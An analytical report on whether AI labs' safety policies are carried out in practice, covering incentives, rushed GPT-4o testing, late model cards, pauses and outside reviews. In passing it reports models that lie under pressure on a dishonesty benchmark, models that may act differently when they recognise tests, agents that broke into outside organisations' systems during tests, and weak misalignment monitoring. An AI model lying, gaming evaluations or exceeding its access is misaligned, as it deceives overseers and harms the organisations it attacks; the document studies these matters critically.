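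Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff in May 2024 that if security conflicted with another priority, they should "do security". This addressed the kind of conflict that Zohar thinks workers watch, but it was only a declaration. Microsoft then tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress in security. For the financial year starting that July, a third of the individual-performance part of their bonuses depended on it. In August the company told all employees that security would be a core priority in their performance reviews. They would have to discuss with their managers what they had done for security, and this could affect their promotions, raises and bonuses.

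The effect on the chief executive's own pay was small. Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. The cut left his total pay about 6.5% lower than it would have been. That total still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, which employees could notice even if they admired the gesture.

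There is no good public evidence on whether the scheme made Microsoft more secure. The company still had security problems in July 2025, when attackers used flaws in its SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. But those flaws may have been older than the scheme, and nobody knows how many others the scheme prevented.

No frontier lab appears to have announced a similar scheme that ties ordinary staff reviews or executive pay to AI safety. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to recommending one. It doesn't require companies to change bonuses, but its examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking among the staff who assess and reduce risks.

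A lab that wanted to copy Microsoft would have to decide what to grade. Security teams can count known flaws and measure how quickly engineers fix them, but a lab can't count the catastrophes it has avoided. Rewarding managers whenever a model passes its safety tests would be a mistake, because it would give them a reason to prefer easy tests and to welcome an oddly low hacking score. Paying teams for having few incidents would encourage them to hide incidents. It would be safer to grade conduct that people can control, such as answering monitoring alarms on time, explaining anomalies in writing and recording who objected to a decision. Staff could still do these things mechanically to earn the grade, so a manager would have to read what they wrote.

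### When safety pays

Incentives can favour safety research as well as speed. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give several reasons why a profit-seeking lab might want safety research. A good reputation for safety probably helps to attract skilled staff and customers, and lowers the risk of an embarrassing incident. The research can also help a company comply with regulations and make its products more useful. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and it made chatbots more helpful.

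Figures on retention and moves between companies seem to support the point about staff. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports research from May 2025 by SignalFire, an investment firm. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Amodei, who had refused to match Meta's very large pay offers, said that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission" and that this couldn't be bought.

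Safety may partly explain these figures, but other explanations are plausible too. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind was only two percentage points, and Google DeepMind doesn't recruit mainly on safety. Anthropic was also growing fast, and people rarely give up shares that are rising in value. SignalFire itself attributed some of the movement between companies to Anthropic being "the hot new startup".

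A company can also lose the benefits of a good reputation. Nolan reports that some prominent safety researchers openly broke with Anthropic before the listing, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day itself. If safety-minded researchers stop applying, Anthropic will lose part of the hiring advantage that its reputation brought, so executives have a commercial reason to take the criticism seriously.

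These rewards are strongest for safety work that outsiders can see or that improves the product. Delaney and colleagues categorised 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty of them were about improving human feedback or understanding what happens inside models. Only one was about deliberately building misaligned models to study them, and none was about controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust. The count is old and leaves out unpublished research, but the pattern is what one would expect if usefulness guides the choice of research.

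Customers and job applicants never hear about most of the safety work that ordinary engineers do. If the engineer in the launch example asks about the odd score and the cause is a broken test, asking does nothing for the company's reputation and may delay the launch by three days, so any reward for it has to come from the engineer's manager.

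## Whether published safety policies were carried out

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a lab followed its published safety policy, because the companies hold most of the records. A lab whose managers reward shipping but never reward awkward questions could publish an excellent policy, change nothing, and look the same as a lab that spent heavily to follow its own. The public evidence consists of the companies' own statements, leaks to reporters, testimony from former employees, and a few reviews by outsiders with some access.

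### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt certain plans, committees and departments because outsiders treat them as signs of a well-run organisation. Having them attracts money, recruits and official approval, whether or not they improve the work. But an organisation that followed every procedure strictly would often work less efficiently. It can avoid this by keeping the procedure on paper, letting staff work much as they did before, and not inspecting the results too closely, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Schools, for example, check teachers' qualifications carefully but rarely check what happens in the classroom. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie, because everyone can assume that colleagues are acting in good faith.

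James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) found that many large American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares never carried them out. This was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board.

AI safety policies are good candidates for decoupling, in which an organization adopts a policy but doesn't follow it in practice. The policies reassure governments, customers and worried recruits, but following them burdens whoever is trying to launch a model. Until 2026 no American law specifically required a lab to follow its own policy. But a gap between policy and practice can also come from vague wording, too few staff or an honest mistake.

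In the earlier example, a new model scores oddly low on a hacking test two days before its launch. If the lab's policy requires a valid test, the lab could follow it despite the delay by postponing the launch for three days and rerunning the test. It could instead follow the policy in form only, by recording the low score as a pass and filing the report on time, though nobody believes the score. A lab could also miss the requirement by never running the test, or its executives could rewrite the policy the week before so that hacking tests can no longer delay a launch.

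A lab can also carry out a policy faithfully and get little from it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) treat this problem as a separate kind of decoupling. It would happen if the lab ran every required test on a model that recognised the tests and behaved differently during them.

Showing that commercial pressure caused any of these outcomes would require evidence of what the decision-makers were weighing, because the outcome alone doesn't establish a motive. Useful evidence would include a launch date set before the tests, or a message overruling an objection because of a rival's plans. Press accounts of one OpenAI launch come close to this kind of evidence.

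### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company promised to score its frontier models on how much they could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, how well they could persuade people and how far they could act on their own. It also promised to release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place.

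GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, was an early test of the new system. In July, three people told The Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that staff had to fit the tests into about a week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the testers had nine days, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their work. Executives wanted to announce the model before Google's developer conference, which opened the day after the launch.

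The first results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough. According to the Journal, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, and staff told senior executives and worked on a fix. In its August safety report, OpenAI rated persuasion a borderline "medium", which the framework allowed. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible told the Post that the tests had been adequate, but that OpenAI was rethinking how it did them.

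Of the cases here, this one has the most direct evidence that a commercial priority shaped how a lab carried out its policy. The sources were anonymous and some were unhappy with the company, but two newspapers gave similar accounts and OpenAI didn't deny the rush. The testers did what the framework required, under conditions that made it hard to find a problem. More time might not have changed the decision, since the published score was within the limit.

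OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework when it revised the document in April 2025, saying it would deal with that risk through its other policies. There is no good evidence that the experience with GPT-4o was the reason, though the change looks like a response to trouble the rule had caused.

### Late safety reports

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and five other companies promised the White House they would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety tests and limitations. xAI wasn't among them, but it signed up to the promises companies made in Seoul the following year.

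| Model | Release | First safety report | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and soon let anyone use it for free. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card (a short public report on a model's abilities and tests) because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

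The April card was short, and critics complained that it left out Google's own framework for dangerous abilities. Fuller documentation later showed that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, though not the danger level. The public might have wanted to know this in March. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

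Whether Google missed a requirement depends on whether a model that millions of people can use still counts as an experiment. OpenAI made a similar distinction that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google was in a close race with OpenAI and releasing models much faster than before, so a wish to save time would explain the delay. This is only an inference, because no insider has described an executive choosing to ship without the model card, and what Google's safety staff thought about it isn't public.

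xAI had more to explain. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a finished version within three months, then missed its own deadline. When it released Grok 4 in July with no safety report, Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers who later supported Jacob Coxon, called the launch reckless. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, but researchers at rival labs don't often criticise a launch in such terms. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false that the company hadn't tested for dangerous abilities.

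The report that xAI published six weeks later supports Hendrycks, so the company seems to have done at least some of the work but failed to publish it on time. xAI doesn't appear to have explained the delay. Former employees have described the company as uninterested in safety, which would fit, but they spoke months later and didn't mention the Grok 4 report. A small, rushed team could also have forgotten a document that no law required.

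California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish this kind of report by the time they release a new frontier model, so delays like these three could lead to a fine.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's finished framework, dated 20 August 2025, included a numerical limit on dishonesty. To measure it, the company used MASK, a benchmark that first finds out what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. xAI would accept a model for release if it lied in fewer than half of the cases.

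xAI's safety framework set a limit of 50% on how often its models could lie on a test, and Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. xAI dated the report of this score the same day as the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the limit before or after seeing the result. Grok 4 had already been on sale since July. Three months after the report, Grok 4.1 scored 46% or 49%, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move such a score by about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% is hard to distinguish from 50%.

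xAI stayed within its limit both times. But a model can meet that limit while lying almost half the time under pressure, so engineers have little reason to make models more honest, and the newer model was less honest than the older one. This is closer to the problem Bromley and Powell describe than to a broken promise. Engineers may also have found honesty under pressure hard to train, since other companies' models lie on such tests too. The scores are not evidence of what xAI's leaders wanted.

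### A gap that nobody noticed

Amodei has said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block enough legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He says Anthropic accepts this because it has seen worrying test results and possible attempts at misuse.

Yet Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters) that guard against help with known chemical and biological weapons. It then made its assessment of that risk less reassuring for the earlier period as well, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the 186-page document.

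The gap looks more like a maintenance failure, and there is no sign that commercial pressure caused it. A company trying to please customers would have loosened the filters deliberately and kept quiet, whereas Anthropic published its mistake. The nuclear industry tries to prevent such failures by writing down who must check each safeguard and how often. Without this kind of maintenance, a policy can fail even when leaders and staff both support it.

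### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

By 2026 OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had adequate safeguards. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI announced a pause in August, the first time it had stopped any development over safety.

OpenAI confirmed the pause but described the danger more cautiously than some press coverage did. On 7 August it determined that Astra, its next major model, might have Critical abilities. When it announced the two-week stop to reinforcement learning on 18 August, its largest planned run and a significant part of the work on Astra were still paused. Some of Astra's training and testing went ahead because it already met the new security rules, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the more secure systems.

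A strict reader of the framework could object that a halt should have covered all of Astra's development. OpenAI could answer that it had found only a possibility, and that the work it allowed was better protected than before. But OpenAI itself wrote the new security rules during those same weeks and decided which work met them.

OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident as well as the framework, and Forlini points out that Astra took no part in that attack. The models that did break into other companies' systems were not at the Critical level, so the rule for dangerous models did not stop them. OpenAI had also monitored only the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training runs in which models used tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that closely watching agents' logs was a basic part of monitoring them.

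OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts estimated for Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is only about 0.2% of the $6.7 billion in revenue that OpenAI reportedly earned in the second quarter. The delay probably cost far more, especially as investors were already disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic. Altman said a new model would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

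Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if a model's abilities outran safety work, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). The pause is consistent with that promise, but also with fear of a second break-in, pressure from the many tech workers who had just called for a slowdown, or a wish to look responsible. Liu's *Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that people online suspected a lab could use a safety pause to disguise a training run that was going badly. They offered no evidence that OpenAI had done so, but an outsider would struggle to tell such a pause from a genuine one.

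The costly new monitoring makes the pause more believable, since a company that only wanted publicity would not have needed to keep paying for it after press coverage ended. However, it is unclear whether the training run for a more powerful model that OpenAI had begun by 28 August was the one it had been holding back. OpenAI also said in its announcement that it would revise the framework to suit more capable models. If the revision relaxes what a Critical rating requires, the rule may never lead to another pause.

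### Anthropic's costly decisions

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic disclosed a temporary pause in some advanced training after three of its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic was the second leading lab to disclose such a pause, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, but it gave only a limited group of organisations access to the first one, Claude Mythos, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi writes that a general release might have given attackers undiscovered flaws in nearly all the world's software, including every major operating system. Anthropic made models of this class generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks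 the company lost a large part of a lead of several months because of the delay.

Anthropic chose safety over revenue when it held back Mythos, but it wasn't clearly following its policy. In its own report on the model, Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to do so. A company can act carefully under a weak policy, or carelessly in areas that a strict policy doesn't cover. For staff, the delay may have been a better guide to their leaders' priorities than the wording of any threshold.

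Anthropic also had self-interested reasons to limit the release. A wave of break-ins using Claude would have badly damaged the company, and the limited release brought it close to some of the largest technology and security firms. Amodei acknowledges that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each of the company's costly choices. thezvi accepts that the costs were real but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

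### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3 of its safety policy replaced this promise with plans and recommendations, which are much weaker.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the least careful ones would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also believes that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to raise standards across the industry, a strategy he calls a "race to the top".

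Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. He reads the new document as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so its value depends mostly on trusting the people in charge. He sees some use in the risk reports and in the requirement that senior officers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve major advances. He also cites Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who follows AI policy, who thinks voluntary self-government has largely failed if Anthropic, while it is ahead, won't meet the rules it recommends to everyone else.

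Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, listed the change among his reasons to doubt Anthropic. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. Calvin also complained that the company had written a separate legal compliance document with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei conceded that some of the other items were mistakes, but not these two. He replied with his own list of decisions that had cost the company money, including supporting SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China.

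Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for the change, which is unusually direct evidence about motive. But it doesn't show whether the company wanted to protect its revenue or sincerely believed that pausing alone would do harm, because either motive would have led to the same change. Either way, the practical result was the same for an engineer who had joined because of the promise to pause.

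### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The rewritten policy soon applied to a real case. One danger it covers is AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, because safety work might fall behind. The previous version would have required tighter security for a model with this ability, backed by the promise to pause.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as low, although the company's best tests of whether its models could automate research had become too easy for them. Anthropic had also changed the definition of the threshold since its previous report. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at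 METR but was giving her own view, went further and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Five days later Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows either basis, but this one let the company accept the outcome without agreeing that its August assessment had been wrong.

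Reaching the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop, because it had already removed that rule. It had done so only nine months earlier, which makes this the clearest example of a commitment rewritten before it would have applied. The old policy might not have forced a pause, however, because Anthropic might have had the required protections ready. The timing also doesn't prove that executives foresaw the problem and removed the rule to avoid it.

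Anthropic may have made the announcement partly because it had incentives to be honest. It was nine days from its stock market listing, and a company that misleads investors can face expensive lawsuits. METR had also just published a contrary view. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, had promised a report on how far Anthropic was complying with its policy, so the company may have planned to make the statement anyway.

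### What METR could check

METR's reviews are a rare case of outsiders comparing a lab's public account with some of its private evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion about automated research in its February risk report. METR later revised its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version, so it seems to have got Anthropic to improve its argument.

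*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

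They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published report could not have found this small, specific gap between how a safeguard looks from outside and how well it works. A study of decoupling would need to measure such gaps.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal report and didn't inspect the monitoring system. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither. The reviewers say Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but didn't change their conclusions.

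METR had far more access for its November study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, including scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had persuaded the reviewers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

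That is a reasonable fear, and acting on it also protects Anthropic's business. The public therefore had to choose between a shallow review it could read in full and a deeper one it had to take largely on trust. An auditor with legal duties might be easier to trust than METR, which depends on a lab's cooperation for its next review. METR did criticize Anthropic, which is some evidence that this dependence hasn't made it timid.

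### Scores for the White House commitments

METR studied one company closely. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using only what the companies had published. All sixteen had signed the eight White House commitments, Apple in 2024 and the others in 2023.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts or limits access to model weights. They searched for documents each company released by the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. For each question, a company scored one point if a document showed that it had met the requirement, and zero if the researchers found no adequate evidence.

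The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because the companies had never agreed to publish proof of what they did, except under one commitment on public reporting. Describing defences against theft in detail may also help a thief. Some companies had little reason to carry out certain commitments because they mostly don't build their own models. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the commitments themselves, which were often vague and had no monitoring system. Their scores can't show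 whether incentives caused the gaps.

The high scores have the opposite weakness. When the researchers judged whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, they deliberately ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This was fair to the companies, but it excluded most of the evidence about how OpenAI treated its safety staff in 2024. OpenAI came first for a period that includes that year, when testers had nine days to test GPT-4o.

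David Robinson oversaw the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches and was the lead writer of the one for Astra. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he resigned in the same week that OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Robinson wrote that AI companies weren't "being nearly careful enough" and that people needed to look beyond rules and laws to culture. He didn't accuse OpenAI of hiding results, and thezvi found plenty of alarming ones in the Astra report. Robinson's complaint is harder to assess than a claim of concealment, because a company can publish bad results in full and on time and then launch anyway.

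## How the companies differ

Robinson's complaint was about culture, which is hard to see from outside. Outsiders can more easily compare each company's written policies on who decides, who can object and what engineers are supposed to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises the policies of nine AI companies as of early June. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also describes those of Microsoft and NVIDIA, which the index leaves out. NVIDIA mainly sells AI chips but also trains models.

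### Who decides and what staff must do

| Company and policy | Who decides on a release | Safety duties for ordinary technical staff | Can a safety group delay a release? | Does the board hear from staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chief executive | None in general, but staff can report breaches | The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve, but the chief executive has the last word | Yes: internal feedback on risk reports, and complaints about the officer |
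| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Company leadership | None in general, but staff can see summaries of test results and report problems | No, the Safety Advisory Group only recommends | Mainly through leadership, with a separate channel for complaints about executives |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | An unnamed "governance function" | None described | Unclear | Not described in the framework |
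| Meta: Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Chief AI Officer | Research or product teams review the assessment of remaining risk | The Director of Alignment and Risk can require more tests or protections | No route described |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Nobody named | "Risk owners" must reduce the risks assigned to them | No such group named | No oversight body named |
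| Microsoft: framework as scored in 2025 | Designated senior executives | None described, but staff can raise concerns anonymously | Unclear | Little or no board role described |
| NVIDIA: framework as scored in 2025 | Not clearly named | Build awareness of risk into daily work | Risk teams have authority to intervene, but their roles are vague | Little or no board role described |
| Z.ai: no published framework | A designated leader, under a Chinese industry pledge (July 2025) | None published | Unknown | Unknown |

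The Anthropic row gives the governance rules from version 3.2, which took effect in April.

Wherever a policy names a decision-maker, it is an executive. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's leaders can decide without consulting the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI also has the strongest written check on its executives, because the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse their decision. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto an ordinary release. The trust gained some influence in April, when Anthropic let it request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

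Google DeepMind's public framework has become less specific about who reviews a plan for handling a dangerous model. Version 2.0 named three councils that might do so. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", which version 3.1 still doesn't identify. Staff may well know from internal documents whom they would need to persuade, but they couldn't tell from the public framework alone.

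Most of these policies allow ordinary engineers to act on safety but require very little of them. NVIDIA's is the clearest exception. Meta and xAI each assign a task to some of the people who build models, though xAI doesn't say who its risk owners are. Some duties exist outside the frameworks, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alarms, so the absence of staff duties from a framework doesn't prove that engineers have none.

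These differences would affect what the engineer with the oddly low hacking score could do. At Anthropic, a reporting policy updated in early 2026 lets staff ask informally whether something might breach the safety policy, so the engineer could raise the question without accusing anyone. An engineer at OpenAI could ask to see a summary of what the Safety Advisory Group concluded about the tests. xAI's framework mentions reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but an odd test score falls far short of such a threat.

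Anthropic also plans to watch its staff more closely once AI dramatically speeds up AI research. It plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether they are people or AI systems. This could catch careless changes that colleagues missed. It could also make worried employees more nervous about looking at results outside their own area, so the company would need to make clear that curiosity about safety isn't suspicious.

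### Twelve policies scored against older industries

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored each company's framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern the whole process, with equal weight for each of these four areas. A practice that the framework didn't mention scored 0%, a bare mention scored 10%, and a complete and exemplary commitment scored 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may" scored lower than firm wording such as "we will".

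One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, and another did it for the other three areas. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so readers can disagree with a particular judgment.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, and the older industries took decades to reach it. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, followed by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which gave G42 an advantage.

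Three of the governance criteria come closest to the question of what staff take their job to be.

The **tone from the top** criterion measured whether each company's framework included a commitment by its leaders to manage risk. Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon each scored 50%, while Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10%.

The risk culture score measured whether each company's framework makes attention to risk part of ordinary work. NVIDIA scored 75%, xAI and Anthropic each scored 50%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower.

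The **speaking up** score measured whether staff can report problems safely. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising that the company wouldn't retaliate. Most of the others scored 10% or lower.

NVIDIA did well on risk culture because its framework describes practices that involve ordinary employees. These include building awareness of risk into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. The company also says it interviews engineering teams about early warning signs and runs regular safety drills. These practices are close to what the nuclear industry's advisers recommended after Chernobyl, and they give technical staff a more definite part in safety than any other framework covered here.

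The study does not establish that NVIDIA has the best safety culture in the industry. NVIDIA's framework scored only 16% overall, and the same few practices earned it credit more than once. The drills also counted towards its score for handling emergencies, and the interviews towards its score for challenging managers' decisions. The study does not show how often the drills take place or whether managers act on what engineers tell them in interviews.

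The eight very low scores for risk culture arose because companies wrote these frameworks mainly to set out danger thresholds, tests and safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for anything written elsewhere. A company could train every new engineer to report strange results, describe the training in its staff handbook and still score zero. The scores do show that most companies didn't think the daily habits of staff belonged in their main public promise about catastrophic risk. A company that leaves these habits out also avoids having to show later that it changed them.

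Anthropic's 40-point gap between its scores for tone and speaking up is probably due more to the criteria than to its leaders. A reporting procedure is easy to write as specific promises. Anthropic's policy offered anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. To judge tone, the researchers had only general statements about responsible development and the company's pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections.

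That pledge was in version 2.2, from May 2025. Anthropic has since replaced it with a weaker one but kept the reporting rules. If the researchers scored the current policy, the gap might be wider.

Every company could improve mostly by borrowing from the others. A framework that combined the best governance provision from each of the twelve would score 75%, one and a half times Anthropic's score. For example, it could include NVIDIA's day-to-day practices, OpenAI's advisory group, and Microsoft's plan for independent internal audit.

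### The Summer 2026 index

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, including public documents, press reports and answers to a survey that five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The indicators had no fixed weights, so each expert could decide which mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades.

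One of the six areas, governance and accountability, covered the company's legal structure, whether the public can read its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The institute scored the quality of the policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points.

| Company | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute | Quality of whistleblowing policy, Future of Life Institute (0 to 10) |
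|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | 4.7 |
| xAI | 16% | F | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received an F. The panel had little information about several of these companies, and Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions. China has no general system for protecting whistleblowers, and its companies publish fewer voluntary promises, partly because they expect the government to set the rules. An F is a fair grade for public accountability when a company has told outsiders almost nothing, but it doesn't show how the company treats an engineer who finds a fault.

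Anthropic's quality scores also include a puzzling 0 out of 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although according to the institute's own summary, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. A correction this small wouldn't change the ranking much, but the scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close that their order means very little.

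Of the nine companies assessed on the 29 points, only Meta got any credit for training staff and managers in how reporting works. None got any credit for measuring whether its reporting system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how often people face retaliation for reporting.

Unlike the study of frameworks, the index considers some of the companies' conduct. Panel members marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. They also considered complaints of retaliation at Google and OpenAI's dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotic feature, though both companies dispute retaliating or gave other reasons. The evidence ends four months before OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and those firings might have affected its grade.

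A record like this depends on what becomes public, so a company where people complain openly will collect embarrassing press reports, while one where nobody dares to complain may have none. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence, and the institute's description of good practice includes one in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute lists no such survey for any of the nine companies, and it acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

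### What xAI's scores measure

xAI is a good test of these ratings because its written commitments scored fairly well and there is unusually harsh testimony about its conduct. Its 50% for tone came partly from a statement that it "seriously considers safety and security" and from warnings about losing control of AI. The 50% for risk culture rested on a plan that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. It earned 75% for speaking up with a commitment to protect whistleblowers, including those who report imminent public dangers to the government.

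Former xAI employees have described a company with almost no safety work, and an engineer is suing xAI for allegedly firing him over safety concerns. These claims may be exaggerated or false, but even if they were all true, they would not change xAI's scores, because Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of companies' frameworks. They acknowledge this, and cite xAI's failure to publish the promised report with Grok 4 as an example of a company not following its own framework.

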